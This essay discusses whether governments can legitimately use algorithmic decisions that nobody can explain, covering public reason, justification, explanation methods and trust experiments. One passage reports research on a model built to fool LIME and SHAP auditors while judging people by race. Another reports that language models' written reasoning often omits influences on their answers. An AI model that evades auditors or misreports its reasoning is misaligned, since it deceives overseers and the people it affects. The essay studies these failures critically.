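Citizens disagree about religion, morality and evidence, yet the same laws bind all of them. The American philosopher John Rawls addressed this problem with the idea of public reason, which requires the state to rely only on grounds that citizens can share. In Estlund's example, even if the Pope had direct access to God's will, a state could not use Catholic doctrine to justify coercing atheists. Acceptable grounds include equal basic liberties, equality of opportunity and, on some accounts, widely accepted science.

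Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, applies the idea of public reason to automated decisions. His main example is a bank whose scoring system rejects a loan application. If the applicant complains, the bank may reply that its model has predicted repayment well in the past. The applicant may still distrust machine learning, or think it unfair to be judged by how other people behaved. If the bank's standards always prevail, its duty to account for itself becomes a formality, but if the applicant's do, one person with unusual views can block even an accurate and fair system. Binns therefore wants the bank to defend its system on moral and scientific grounds that all reasonable people could accept.

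This test restricts both the decision-maker and the person complaining. A letting agency could not defend scores that copied landlords' past discrimination against a religious group, and if it removed that bias, a tenant from the favoured religion could not complain about losing his advantage. Scientific grounds are harder to judge. Women may drive more responsibly than men on average, but being a woman does not itself cause careful driving, and reasonable people disagree about whether such a correlation justifies treating someone differently.

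Binns thinks that opaque models may sometimes pass the test. If an authority's only explanation is that a neural network produced the result, people may decide that its justification "fails by default". But he adds that a system's purpose can matter more than how it works. Citizens might care less about how a model weighs Ana's file than about whether the agency built it to find poor households or to cut spending.

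The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure is stricter and would legally require organisations to show that they can explain and justify automated decisions that affect people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities. In his view, decisions about such important interests need public reasons that others can examine, and nobody can translate the inner workings of an inscrutable model into such reasons.

Da Silva (2023), in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, replies that this argument can mean two things. It may mean that people must know how a model works, but public reason has never required that in medicine, where doctors have long prescribed lithium and aspirin without understanding exactly how they work. Or it may mean that officials need good reasons for allowing the model's use, which they can have even if nobody can interpret it.

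A new diagnostic tool usually starts in clinical trials, often supervised by an ethics board. If it counts as a medical device, a regulator reviews its safety and effectiveness. Where the state pays for health care, officials then decide whether to fund it, and doctors who use it must follow professional standards. Each stage produces evidence for or against using the tool, and none requires anyone to know how it works. Da Silva admits that critics find the standards of evidence too low and that some tools escape review, but drugs and other devices have similar problems. He would strengthen the reviews and add regular outside audits after a tool's release. With these changes, he defends using at least the lower-risk tools.

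Da Silva extends the argument to rationing, using a test by Norman Daniels and James Sabin. The test requires that decisions be public, that they rest on grounds the people concerned can be expected to accept as relevant, that people be able to appeal, and that regulation secure these three conditions. He thinks opaque AI can pass this test. This is convincing when a health service is deciding whether to buy a tool, because it can publish the trial results and hear objections. It is less convincing when the tool's output determines who is treated. A patient whom the model ranked too low for an operation cannot tell whether the grounds were relevant, since nobody knows what they were. An authority may therefore be able to justify adopting an opaque model without being able to justify each of its results.

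### Justifying decisions without explaining them

Several writers think the demand for explanations has distracted people from the more important question of whether a decision was right. Gillis and Simons (2019), in *Explanation < Justification*, argue that institutions should have to justify how they designed and used a decision system, including the aims they gave it. A technical account of a model can leave those choices unexamined. A loan applicant might learn from it how heavily the lender's model weighs her income, but not why the lender built the model to predict profit instead of repayment. Gillis and Simons also want institutions to answer to regulators, who have expertise and the power to punish, rather than to individuals acting alone.

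They write mainly about private companies, but the distinction also applies to Robodebt, because the Australian government could have explained the debts but not justified them.

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, makes a related argument about credit scoring. Despite the title, he wants to keep technical explanation and add legal justification to it. He distinguishes how someone reaches a conclusion from the grounds that support it. In one of his examples, a rejected applicant learns that his age, 55, contributed 40 per cent towards the rejection. In another, the applicant learns that the lender would have approved him at 50 or younger. He cannot become younger, and neither explanation establishes whether the lender may lawfully hold his age against him. But without the technical explanation, he would not have known that his age counted and would have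 had no reason to raise the legal question.

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) go further in *Justifiability and AI*, holding that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can explain it. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. John, for example, gives blood because he suspects he has a contagious disease and knows the blood service will test him for it. This explains what he did but does not justify it, since his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk. Babic and colleagues think people can supply normative reasons for a model's decisions even though current methods of explanation fail to reveal its motivating reasons.

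They apply this to Tom, whom an algorithm has placed low in the queue for a kidney. Nobody can tell him what the model responded to. But the people who run the queue can consider how badly he needs a kidney, how likely a transplant is to succeed and how he compares with other patients, and they can insist that his race not count. If these considerations support his place in the queue, he has a justification for it.

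However, in one of the same paper's examples, justification depends on explanation. Babic and colleagues imagine a queue of a hundred patients in which all fifty White patients come before all fifty Black patients. They find it hard to see how this could be justifiable, but add that it might be if coin flips had decided the order. The order is the same in both versions, so nobody can judge it without knowing how it came about. Even people who care only about justification therefore need enough of an explanation to distinguish a lottery from racial preference.

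Justifications also depend on facts about the person. The agency can easily justify refusing a carer's allowance when the relative lives in a care home, but this does not justify refusing Rosa, whose father lives with her. Someone has to notice that the program relied on a false address. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, define justifiability as an algorithm's ability to help people understand why its decision is correct. They argue that this serves fairness, trust and people's ability to contest decisions better than openness about how the algorithm works. By their definition, a justification for Rosa would have to address her own case and would probably mention where her father lives. If it did, it would give her much of what defenders of explanation want.

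Babic and colleagues compare their proposal with an appeal court, which reviews whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound, not what actually motivated the judge. But a trial judge has already stated reasons, whereas someone must find reasons for an opaque model's result afterward. Babic and colleagues see no problem with this, but American and English courts generally refuse to let an authority replace its original grounds with new ones. An official could avoid the difficulty by settling on adequate reasons before deciding, but the decision would then rest on those reasons rather than on the model's output.

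Lazar objects that such a justification addresses only the ends of power, not how officials use it or who may hold it. He adds that people may need explanations most when a decision was unjustified. In that case there is no justification to give, but the person can still learn what went wrong.

### Accuracy in medicine and in government

Another defence of opaque systems is that they produce better results. Alex John London argues that doctors should not put explainability before accuracy where they know little about the underlying causes of a disease. Buijsman quotes his warning that doing so can harm "patients whose diseases go undiagnosed". Suppose an opaque program finds tumours in 90 of 100 patients with cancer, and an explainable one finds them in 80. Choosing the explainable program would leave ten more people without a diagnosis, and a doctor's understanding of how it missed their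 tumours would hardly justify that to them.

The choice between accuracy and explainability may not always be so stark, because empirical studies have not found that more explainable systems are consistently less accurate. Not everyone in medicine accepts London's conclusion, either. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of 34 publications, found no consensus on whether clinical AI must be explainable and no trend towards one.

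Lazar replies first that if good results were enough to justify a government, nobody could object to a wise and kind dictator. He thinks people have good reason to overthrow such a dictator, because equality and self-government matter in themselves. This will not persuade those who, like Raz, judge authority by how well it governs.

His other reply does not depend on that disagreement. He thinks people accept an opaque medical treatment because of three features of medicine that state power often lacks:

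- **Testable outcomes.** Researchers can compare treated and untreated patients and measure how often a method works.
- **Warranted trust.** In a well-run health system, patients have good reason to trust their doctors without checking every decision.
- **Aligned interests.** The doctor and the patient both want the patient to recover.

Bail decisions often lack the first feature. If a judge detains a man because a program predicts that he would be rearrested, nobody can observe what he would have done if released. Lazar thinks there is no fact of the matter about this. A court system could show judges the scores in a random half of cases and compare the overall results, so Lazar goes slightly too far in also calling randomised trials inconceivable here. But even a successful trial would not show whether this man would have offended.

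The other two features were missing in several of the cases already described. Australian officials left legal advice against Robodebt in draft, which gave the public little reason to trust them. A benefits agency under pressure to cut spending saves money when it wrongly refuses someone, whereas a doctor normally gains nothing by missing a tumour. Some government uses are closer to medicine. A city that uses an opaque model to choose restaurants for hygiene inspections soon learns whether the inspectors find violations, and it can learn what the model misses by inspecting other restaurants at random.

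Even when outcomes can be tested, an accurate system may not lead to accurate decisions if people have the final word. Buijsman describes an experiment in which participants tried to identify deceptive hotel reviews. Those working alone were right 55.5 per cent of the time. Those who could consult a system that was right 86 per cent of the time scored 53.9 per cent, because they usually kept their own answer when it differed from the system's. In another study, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with the help of AI. Those whose system was 85 per cent accurate did worse than those whose system was 75 per cent accurate, apparently because they made less effort.

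These results show that an authority cannot defend its decisions by citing the accuracy of its software alone, though they do not show that explanations would have helped. Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system still leads to better final decisions, its outcomes give no reason to object to it.

### What a 95 per cent success rate leaves open

An accuracy rate describes many decisions together. Suppose 10,000 people claim Rosa's allowance and 9,000 of them qualify. The agency's program is right about 95% of the people who qualify and 95% of those who do not. It therefore refuses 950 of the 1,000 who do not qualify, but also 450 of the 9,000 who do. Of the 1,400 people it refuses, almost a third should have received the money.

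The agency can truthfully tell all 1,400 people it refused that its program is 95 per cent accurate. This does not help the 450 who were wrongly refused show that they are among the mistakes, because the agency can truthfully say the same to the 950 who were correctly refused. The figure may even harm them. An official who hears Rosa's complaint might think she has only a 5 per cent chance of being right, when 32 per cent of refusals are wrong.

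A better program would make fewer mistakes, but it would not solve this problem. At 99 per cent accuracy, the agency would wrongly refuse 90 people instead of 450. Those 90 would be no more able to identify the mistake, and officials would have more reason to doubt them.

A defender of accuracy could answer that no useful procedure is perfect. Buijsman interprets the case for accuracy through Rawls's idea of imperfect procedural justice, under which a procedure is just if it gives the right result often enough. A particular result is justified if it comes from applying that procedure consistently. The standard example is a criminal trial, which sometimes convicts an innocent person. But a trial gets good results partly by letting the accused see the evidence and answer it. The comparison therefore gives little support to a procedure without this step, unless another safeguard replaces it.

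### Whether human officials are any less opaque

Critics of explanation requirements also see a double standard. Nobody can directly observe how an official reasons, and people often explain their own decisions wrongly. If citizens accept a short statement of reasons from a judge, it seems unfair to demand a full account of a computer model. Lazar cites John Zerilli and colleagues for this objection, and Babic and colleagues likewise compare the human mind to a black box.

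Lazar rejects such a gloomy view of human reasoning, but he mainly argues that the explanations he wants do not depend on anyone's private thoughts. A benefits officer can state which procedure she followed, what evidence she used and who authorised her, even if she does not know whether a headache affected her judgement. Lazar thinks agencies could explain their algorithms in a similar way with existing technology. This answers the charge of a double standard, because the same requirements apply to people and machines.

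Maclure accepts that individual reasoning is fallible and partly hidden, but points out that court proceedings and administrative review make people state their reasons and expose them to criticism. He thinks nothing comparable exists for inscrutable models. Da Silva replies that medical trials and regulators provide this scrutiny for AI. But a regulator examines a tool as a whole, whereas a tribunal examines one decision and can ask the clerk which entry in Rosa's file she relied on. If the model is inscrutable, nobody can give the tribunal a reliable answer. *Metarules, Judgment and the Algorithmic Future of Financial Regulation in the UK* makes a similar point about solicitors. Clients often accept legal advice without hearing all the reasoning behind it, but the solicitor must be ready to justify it if required.

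Other writers deny that people and models are equally opaque. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* notes that people know a lot about the social norms behind human decisions. If an office refuses an unusual number of claims from one ethnic group, investigators can examine its instructions, its staff training and common prejudices, even if no clerk admits to bias. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* adds that people who give a reason often try to act in line with it afterwards. A clerk who tells Rosa that only her father's address counted against her has some incentive to ignore her earnings next time. When a separate program explains a model's output, the explanation does not change how the model treats the next claimant.

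Scale is one reason for the higher standard that Günther and Kasirzadeh defend for some algorithms. A faulty model can affect every claim in the country, whereas a prejudiced clerk affects only the claims she handles. Lazar observes that the head of the company behind COMPAS could influence bail decisions in many jurisdictions by telling engineers to adopt a different understanding of fairness. Previously, no individual could do that except through legislation or the courts. This reach justifies closer scrutiny of COMPAS than of any single judge, although it would equally justify closer scrutiny of a national rulebook that people apply by hand.

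### Decisions that each side would permit

The table applies each writer's conditions to particular decisions. Some examples are the writers' own, and others extend their arguments to new cases.

| Writer | When an authority may use a system that nobody can explain | Permitted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maclure | When little is at stake for anyone's wellbeing, rights or opportunities | Timing traffic lights | Refusing a benefit |
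| Da Silva | When the risk is fairly low and the system has passed rigorous tests | Recommending treatment for depression | Using an untested diagnostic tool |
| London | When it is more accurate and doctors know little about the underlying causes | Finding tumours on scans | Using a less accurate tool just because it is explainable |
| Babic and colleagues | When it is reliable and there is an acceptable moral defence of its process or results | Ranking kidney patients by need and chance of success | Ranking them by race |
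| Lazar | When the community can still check the rules, evidence and authority behind it | Using a well-documented model under public oversight | Detaining people on the basis of a secret score |
| Buijsman | When a person can explain the final decision without referring to it | Paying clear insurance claims automatically | Having officials merely check the program's verdicts |

Buijsman's approach is the easiest to apply to a benefits agency because it changes the role of the software and does not require anyone to interpret the software. In one of his examples, a medical tool suggests which tests to run on a patient who may have sepsis, and the doctor bases the diagnosis on the test results, which she can explain. A benefits program could likewise suggest which documents an official should request from Rosa and leave the decision to the official.

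His insurance example, which he takes from Zerilli and colleagues, involves more automation. A program pays the claims it scores highly and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without its help. If Rosa's agency did this with its 95 per cent accurate program, it would pay 8,600 claims automatically, including 50 that it should have refused. Officials would decide the other 1,400, including 450 from eligible people, who would each get a decision from someone who could explain it. The officials might still guess that the program had given these claims low scores and become too ready to refuse them. The agency could reduce this risk by mixing in some claims that the program would have paid, without telling the officials which ones.

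This arrangement depends on automating only the decisions that nobody wants to contest. It would not work for allocating kidneys, because moving one patient up the queue moves another down.

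## What explanations of algorithms can tell people

The argument from opacity also depends on its second premise, that nobody can explain some algorithmic decisions to the people subject to them. Computer scientists have several methods for explaining a model's output, some of which work on any model, however complicated. Whether the premise is true therefore depends on whether these methods supply the kind of explanation an authority owes.

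### A score that anyone can add up

Suppose a housing-benefit agency gives every claim a fraud-risk score. If the score reaches 55, the agency suspends payment and investigates. Nadia declares an income of €820 a month. She moved house in the spring and opened a new bank account soon afterwards. The agency starts every claimant at 20 points and adds more for three facts:

| Fact about the claimant | Points added |
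|---|---|
| Monthly income below €1,000 | 20 |
| New bank account in the past year | 25 |
| Moved house in the past year | 5 |

Nadia scores 20 + 20 + 25 + 5 = 70 and loses her payments. The scoring system is an *interpretable model*, one whose workings people can follow directly. She can check the addition and dispute any entry. She can also see that if she had kept her old bank account, she would have scored 45 and kept her payments, while staying in her old flat would only have lowered her score to 65.

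Simple models can predict well. In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists* (2017), Angelino and colleagues used records of people COMPAS had scored in Florida to build a short list of rules based on age, sex and earlier offences. The list predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS. An agency that defends an opaque model by its accuracy should therefore first have to show that a simple one is less accurate.

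Nadia still does not know why a new bank account suggests fraud. She may also wonder why the agency holds her low income against her, since that income entitles her to the benefit. The table explains her score completely but does not justify the choice of facts used to calculate it.

### Dividing a score among its causes

Suppose the agency replaces the table with a learned model that combines the same three facts in ways nobody wrote down. The model gives Nadia a score of 68. *Feature attribution* divides such a score among the facts that went into it. A common version uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's joint winnings among its players.

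The method needs someone to compare Nadia with. Let this be a reference claimant who earns €1,500, has not moved and has kept her old account. An analyst gives this person Nadia's characteristics in every possible combination and runs the model each time:

| Characteristics taken from Nadia | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Income | 26 |
| Move | 20 |
| Account | 32 |
| Income and move | 38 |
| Income and account | 44 |
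| Move and account | 38 |
| All three | 68 |

How much Nadia's income adds depends on what the analyst has already changed. It adds 6 points if it comes first, 18 if it follows the move alone, 12 if it follows the account alone, and 30 if it comes last. Income comes first in two of the six possible orders and last in two, so its Shapley value, the average across all six, is (6 + 6 + 18 + 12 + 30 + 30) ÷ 6 = 17. The same calculation gives 11 for the move and 20 for the account. Adding these three values to the reference score of 20 gives Nadia's result, 20 + 17 + 11 + 20 = 68.

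Without the move, Nadia would have scored 44, as the row for income and account shows. Because the sum looks like the points table, she might subtract 11 from 68 and wrongly conclude that she would have scored 57 and still lost her payments. The 11 points for the move are an average over several hypothetical claimants, most of whom differ from her in more than one way. They also depend on the choice of reference claimant. If that person had also moved house, the move would have received no points.

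This kind of misreading is hard to avoid. Bilodeau and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024) that, for many ordinary types of model, using Shapley values and similar methods to infer how the model would respond to a change in its inputs can be no better than random guessing. Claimants usually want to know how such a change would affect the result.

### What would have changed the result

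A *counterfactual explanation* answers that question by naming a change in the inputs that would have led to a different outcome. The analyst raises Nadia's income in small steps and finds that at €1,040 her score drops to 54. The agency can then write, "Had your monthly income been €1,040 instead of €820, we would not have suspended your payments." It can do this without looking inside the model or disclosing trade secrets.

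In Nadia's case the sentence is true but of little use. She cannot simply decide to earn more, and if she earned more, she might lose the benefit. The sentence would help her if the agency had recorded her income wrongly, because she would know which figure to correct.

The agency could also have truthfully written that she would have kept her payments if she had not moved, or if she had kept her old account. Someone has to choose between these explanations, and she cannot tell how they chose. Pamuk argues that this choice gives the state power over the person who receives the explanation. Existing methods usually find only a few counterfactuals, and some of the best find just one. Software that picks the smallest change does not account for how hard that change would be for her, while designers who have it pick what they think is best for her are making a personal decision on her behalf.

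Pamuk adds that people who follow such advice come to fit the model's patterns, which makes the model more accurate and harder to reform. Counterfactuals also present the refusal as something for the individual to fix, which draws attention away from the rule. This objection is weaker when people already accept the rule. For example, an applicant who misses a deadline by a day mainly needs to know the date.

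### Two accurate models, two reasons

Suppose the agency's engineers had drawn up a second points table, identical to the first except that a new account adds 5 points and a move adds 25. In the agency's past cases, people who moved usually also opened a new account. Anyone who did both, or neither, gets the same score from either table. The results differ only for people on low incomes who did one without the other.

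Suppose a test on 1,000 past claims includes 40 such people, 20 who only moved and 20 who only changed accounts, with two frauds in each group. The first table flags the 20 who changed accounts, and the second flags the 20 who moved. Each catches two frauds, misses two and wrongly flags 18 people. Since the tables agree on the other 960 claims, they are equally accurate overall.

Nadia scores 70 on both tables. Under the first table the main reason is her bank account, and under the second it is her move. If she can prove that her landlord sold the building and she had to leave, she answers the second reason but not the first. Each reason accurately describes how its table works, and neither table is opaque.

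Computer scientists call this *model multiplicity*. The statistician Leo Breiman called it the "Rashomon effect" in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. An explanation can therefore describe a model accurately and still leave out why the agency used that model. If the engineers stopped at the first table that worked, the agency has no good answer to why Nadia's account counted for more than her move. It could supply one by choosing between equally accurate models on grounds it is willing to state, such as preferring facts that claimants can easily document.

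### Whether explanations match what the model did

Shapley values and counterfactuals are *post hoc explanations*, produced by a separate method after the model gives its output. Such an explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes what the model did. If the model uses three facts about a person, an analyst can test it on all eight combinations. With 300 facts, there are more combinations than atoms in the observable universe, so explanation software tests a small sample. Many of the sampled combinations describe people who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with adult grandchildren.

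Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). SHAP is software that estimates Shapley values, and LIME fits a simple formula to the model's results for slightly altered copies of a case. The researchers built a program to predict reoffending that judged real people by race alone. It also learned to recognise the artificial cases that LIME and SHAP generate, and judged those by a harmless characteristic. The explanations mostly pointed to the harmless characteristic. An agency would have to build such a program deliberately, but an auditor who saw only the explanations might not notice that it judged people by race.

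Even when analysts are honest, different methods can give conflicting explanations. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they often ran into this problem. They then compared six methods, which often identified different features as the most important. Many practitioners settled such conflicts by relying on whichever method they preferred.

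Explanation methods disagree slightly in Nadia's case. Shapley values attribute 20 points to her account and 17 to her income. If the analyst instead removes one characteristic at a time, the two matter equally, because removing either one lowers her score by 30 points. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. An agency that wanted to play down the role of income could therefore choose Shapley values without saying anything false.

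### Reasons written by language models

A language model can read Nadia's file, recommend suspension and write two clear paragraphs about her circumstances that look much more like an official letter. Researchers test whether such reasons are faithful by introducing a known influence on the model's answer and checking whether its explanation includes that influence.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave multiple-choice questions to two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Some questions came with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. Reasoning that omitted the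 hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it.

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton and colleagues, 2025) tested language models' explanations in settings closer to public decisions. Some explanations hid the influence of social stereotypes, and some given for answers to medical questions misreported which evidence had affected the answers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the total, and another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method children learn at school, carrying the one.

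Other evidence is more favourable. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in 2025 that when a clue was too complicated for a model to use without writing out its reasoning, that reasoning almost always revealed the clue. Written reasoning may therefore record long calculations fairly well but quick influences poorly. But the influences that matter most in a benefits office, such as a foreign surname, are probably quick ones.

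Newer models have replaced all the ones tested, so the percentages do not describe current systems. An agency can run a similar test on its own system. It can resubmit Nadia's file with only the surname changed, do the same for several hundred other claimants, and check whether the recommendations shift while the written reasons stay the same. This would reveal a bias across many cases, but it would not always establish what decided Nadia's case.

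### Explanations as statements of reasons

The agency owes Nadia a statement of reasons that she can challenge, and the four kinds of explanation meet this standard to different degrees:

| Explanation | What Nadia could challenge | Could it serve as a statement of reasons? |
|---|---|---|
| Points table | Each entry, the sum and each scoring rule | Yes, if the law lets the agency apply these rules |
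| Shapley values | The entries, but no rule that connects them with the result | No, it only resembles one |
| Counterfactual | The fact it names, and whether the change would have mattered | Only as part of one |
| Language model's account | Grounds that may have played no part | No, unless an official checks the grounds and decides on them |

The condition in the last row matters because courts generally do not let authorities add new reasons after a decision. If an official reads the model's account, checks each point against the file and suspends the payments on those grounds, the reasons are her own, and it makes little difference that the model suggested them. If she signs without checking, the real ground is the model's recommendation. "We suspended your payments because your score was 68" would then be more honest than a page of well-written reasons, although it would give Nadia almost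 nothing to respond to.

Even the points table can support only a limited decision. Moving house and changing banks are lawful, and even together they do not prove fraud. An accurate account of the score could explain why the agency looked into Nadia's claim. But to make her repay money, the agency would need evidence that she had broken a rule, and no explanation of a risk score can provide that.

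The second premise is therefore true of only some decisions. An agency can fully explain a decision based on the points table. For a large learned model, it can make true statements about how different inputs would change the output, but it may be unable to state any rule that produced the output.

### Explaining the design instead of the output

*Design publicity* means publishing what people need to know to judge whether a decision system is justified, without trying to explain each result. An agency would disclose the system's goal, how engineers turned that goal into something a computer can measure, and how well the system performed in tests. The agency would also have to prove that it applies the same system to everyone.

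Nadia's agency might want to stop false claims without harming honest tenants. To train the model, engineers would need a measurable stand-in for fraud, such as past cases in which the agency recovered money, though many of those would have been innocent mistakes. They would also have to decide how many honest tenants the agency may wrongly suspect to catch one more fraud. If they maximise the share of correct predictions, they treat suspending an honest tenant and missing a fraud as equally bad. A tenants' association could object to that choice, and an auditor could ask whether the test data included enough recent immigrants. Nadia's Shapley values would not show the agency's goal, the stand-in for fraud, how the errors were weighed or who was in the test data.

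An agency can prove consistency without revealing its program, by using cryptographic methods to show that it ran the same program on every file. But if the agency retrains its model every few months, Nadia's result may depend on the week she applied. The agency should then announce each change and give a reason for it, such as a large gain in accuracy.

Pamuk defends a similar approach, which she calls system-level justification. She argues that the public should receive information it can understand about the system as a whole, and that this information should address whether the system's benefits and burdens are defensible. One of her examples is "Catch and Revoke", a policy that the US State Department announced in March 2025. Under the policy, the department uses AI to search foreign students' social media for support of groups the government lists as terrorist, and can then revoke their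 visas. News outlets reported 1,400 revocations in the first month and a half. If the department published the phrases its program flags as suspicious, students would know what to avoid writing, but the public would still not know what counts as support, how often the program is wrong, or who answers for its mistakes.

Design publicity cannot reveal an error in one person's file, as Rosa's case showed. To fill this gap, *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* proposes that an authority that cannot explain each output should publish stable principles about what the system will and will not do, send short letters of reasons when the consequences are serious, and let people contest the outcome. The letters are the difficult part because, if nobody knows why the model scored Nadia at 68, a truthful letter can list the facts the model used and the system's purpose, but anything more specific would be a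 guess.

### Canada's visa triage

Canada's immigration department chose an interpretable model, but applicants still do not know why they are refused. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the department's official account of its system with what applicants write online. The system sorts temporary visa applications by complexity and can find an applicant eligible, but it cannot refuse anyone. Officers make the final decision on every application, and the department does not tell them which rules the system applied or what its analysis found.

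The model is a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question. Reviewers from Canada's National Research Council praised its transparency but recommended trying more complex types of model. The department kept the decision tree because it is easier to explain. It also published an impact assessment with 65 questions about risk, only nine of which require more than a short or fixed answer. The assessment rates the system's effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact" and does not explain in any detail which features the model uses.

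Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration and closely read the roughly 5 per cent that concerned this type of visa. Applicants asked each other how much money they should have in the bank, whether a US visa would speed things up, and whether a family should apply together. One person wrote about a friend who had declared C$1,500 for a planned layover of about four hours in Canada. The refusal letter said the friend's finances were insufficient to support the purpose of his travel, and the writer asked, "Is this not enough?"

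That letter has the form of a statement of reasons. It cites a paragraph of the regulations and a ground, but does not give the figure that would have been enough. Readers of the forum tried to work it out from other people's results. Das and colleagues point out that this helps people in common circumstances more than people in unusual ones, and that guesses about the criteria may encourage applicants to misrepresent themselves. Officials then have more to verify, which delays everyone.

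Forum users are not a representative sample of applicants, and their posts rarely mention algorithms. Officers write the refusals, so much of the confusion comes from human decisions and standard wording, and would exist without the software. The study therefore does not show that the decision tree made refusals harder to understand, but it does show that an interpretable model is of little use to people who never see its rules. The department's choice made the system easier for reviewers to check, but the man with C$1,500 could still only ask strangers what he had done wrong.

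### What makes people accept a decision

Several experiments have measured how explanations affect what people think of automated decisions. Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, used two scenarios, a refused visa application and a suspicion of welfare fraud. He varied whether the algorithm was open to inspection and whether the authority explained it. Explanation increased trust more than access did, and some of this effect extended to trust in the human official. The effects differed between the scenarios. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025) repeated the experiment in China in *A Replication of Explaining Why the Computer Says No*. Explanation again increased trust, but access mattered as well.

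The Dutch police use software to assess reports of online trade fraud, such as fake web shops (Utrecht University, *Increasing trust in the police*). *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025) tested a mock version of such a tool on representative samples. In the first experiment, 717 people were told the procedure, the reasons for the recommendation, both or neither. Every kind of explanation increased trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. The second experiment, with 1,005 people, added instructions for getting the result they wanted. An earlier summary, *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (2021), called the effect of these instructions "limited but real".

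The researchers suggest that people may respond to a government's effort to explain itself, whatever the explanation contains. If so, an empty or mistaken explanation might work almost as well as a good one. The experiments did not test this, because no group received a false explanation. They also measured trust, which is related to perceived legitimacy but distinct from it.

Two studies asked about legitimacy directly. Waldman and Martin (2022), in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, recruited 294 Americans online to rate public decisions made by a computer program, while another 305 rated the same decisions made by people. Each participant read 30 short descriptions, about matters ranging from potholes to parole, and moved a slider to show how far they agreed that the decision was legitimate. The scale ran from −100 to +100. The descriptions varied the share of wrong decisions and the form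 of oversight:

| Who decided, and under what oversight | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Program, with a professional hired to oversee the decision | +8.9 |
| Program, with a notice that a program decides | −3.9 |
| Program, with neither | −26.4 |
| People | −8.7 |

A single sentence about a hired professional raised a program's rating by about 35 points compared with no oversight. Each additional 10 percentage points of wrong decisions lowered the rating by about 11 points. The sentence therefore offset roughly 30 percentage points of extra mistakes, although raters were not told that the professional had corrected any. The benefit of oversight over a notice was largest for parole, at 19 points, and was not statistically significant for potholes.

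Martin and Waldman's companion study of decisions by companies, *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, reports nine surveys with between 384 and 538 participants each. Human oversight did not improve legitimacy ratings in these surveys, and in one it lowered them by 6 points compared with a notice. A right of appeal was the only safeguard that clearly raised ratings, by 5 to 8 points in two of the four surveys that tested safeguards. People also judged decisions by their results, and in one survey an unfavourable outcome lowered ratings by 44 points.

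Neither study tested explanations, and both used an online panel that does not represent the American population. It is also unclear how well such findings compare, because a review of 83 papers, cited in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), found that researchers had studied trust in AI-assisted decisions in inconsistent ways. In one of the two studies, a sentence about oversight made a large difference to the ratings of public decisions, but in the other, on companies, even a right of appeal did not make up for an unfavourable outcome.

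Officials may react differently from citizens. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen's *Just Like I Thought* tested a mock predictive policing system on Dutch police officers. Explanations did not affect the officers' trust. The officers followed recommendations that matched their own professional judgement, so a good explanation may fail to persuade an official whose first impression was wrong.

### Trust that an authority has not earned

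De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht argue that authorities may not need full transparency to be seen as legitimate, because giving justifications for decisions could be enough. They note that coercion is costly and that democracies depend on people's willingness to accept decisions. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* also deals with perceived legitimacy, which a false explanation could produce if nobody saw through it. The paper's proposal therefore depends heavily on its requirement that people be able to contest decisions before an impartial reviewer.

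*Public Trust, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Use of Algorithms in Criminal Justice* distinguishes trust, an attitude, from trustworthiness, which makes that attitude fitting. People have to depend on the police and the courts because the state has a monopoly on the use of force. A fully trustworthy institution is competent at what people depend on it to do, is organised so that its staff will do it, and gives people adequate reason to believe both.

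The paper illustrates the need for good organisation with the Rampart scandal, in which as many as 70 Los Angeles police officers were implicated in misconduct that included stealing cocaine from evidence lockers. An internal inquiry blamed inadequate supervision. Such weak supervision would have made the department less trustworthy even if no officer had taken advantage of it. Similarly, a court that relies on a risk score it cannot check has a weakness in its procedures, even if the score happens to be accurate and fair. The paper also counts a decision as opaque if people cannot easily understand how the judge used the score, so publishing COMPAS's weights would not have fully solved Eric Loomis's problem.

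The paper accepts that a trustworthy institution could lose legitimacy because citizens do not trust it. This is hard to accept if legitimacy is a moral right, since a campaign of lies could then deprive an honest court of its right to judge. The opposite case is less difficult, since a court that people trust only because it misled them is still not trustworthy, and so on this account lacks something that legitimacy requires.

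Martin and Waldman's results suggest how much a misleading explanation could conceal. When participants learned that a decision rested partly on race, their ratings fell by about 40 points, and a right of appeal barely offset the drop. They reacted this way only because the description mentioned race. Slack and colleagues' program used race but produced explanations that mostly attributed its decisions to other factors. If participants had seen those explanations instead, they would have had no reason to lower their ratings, even though the decisions would have been just as discriminatory.

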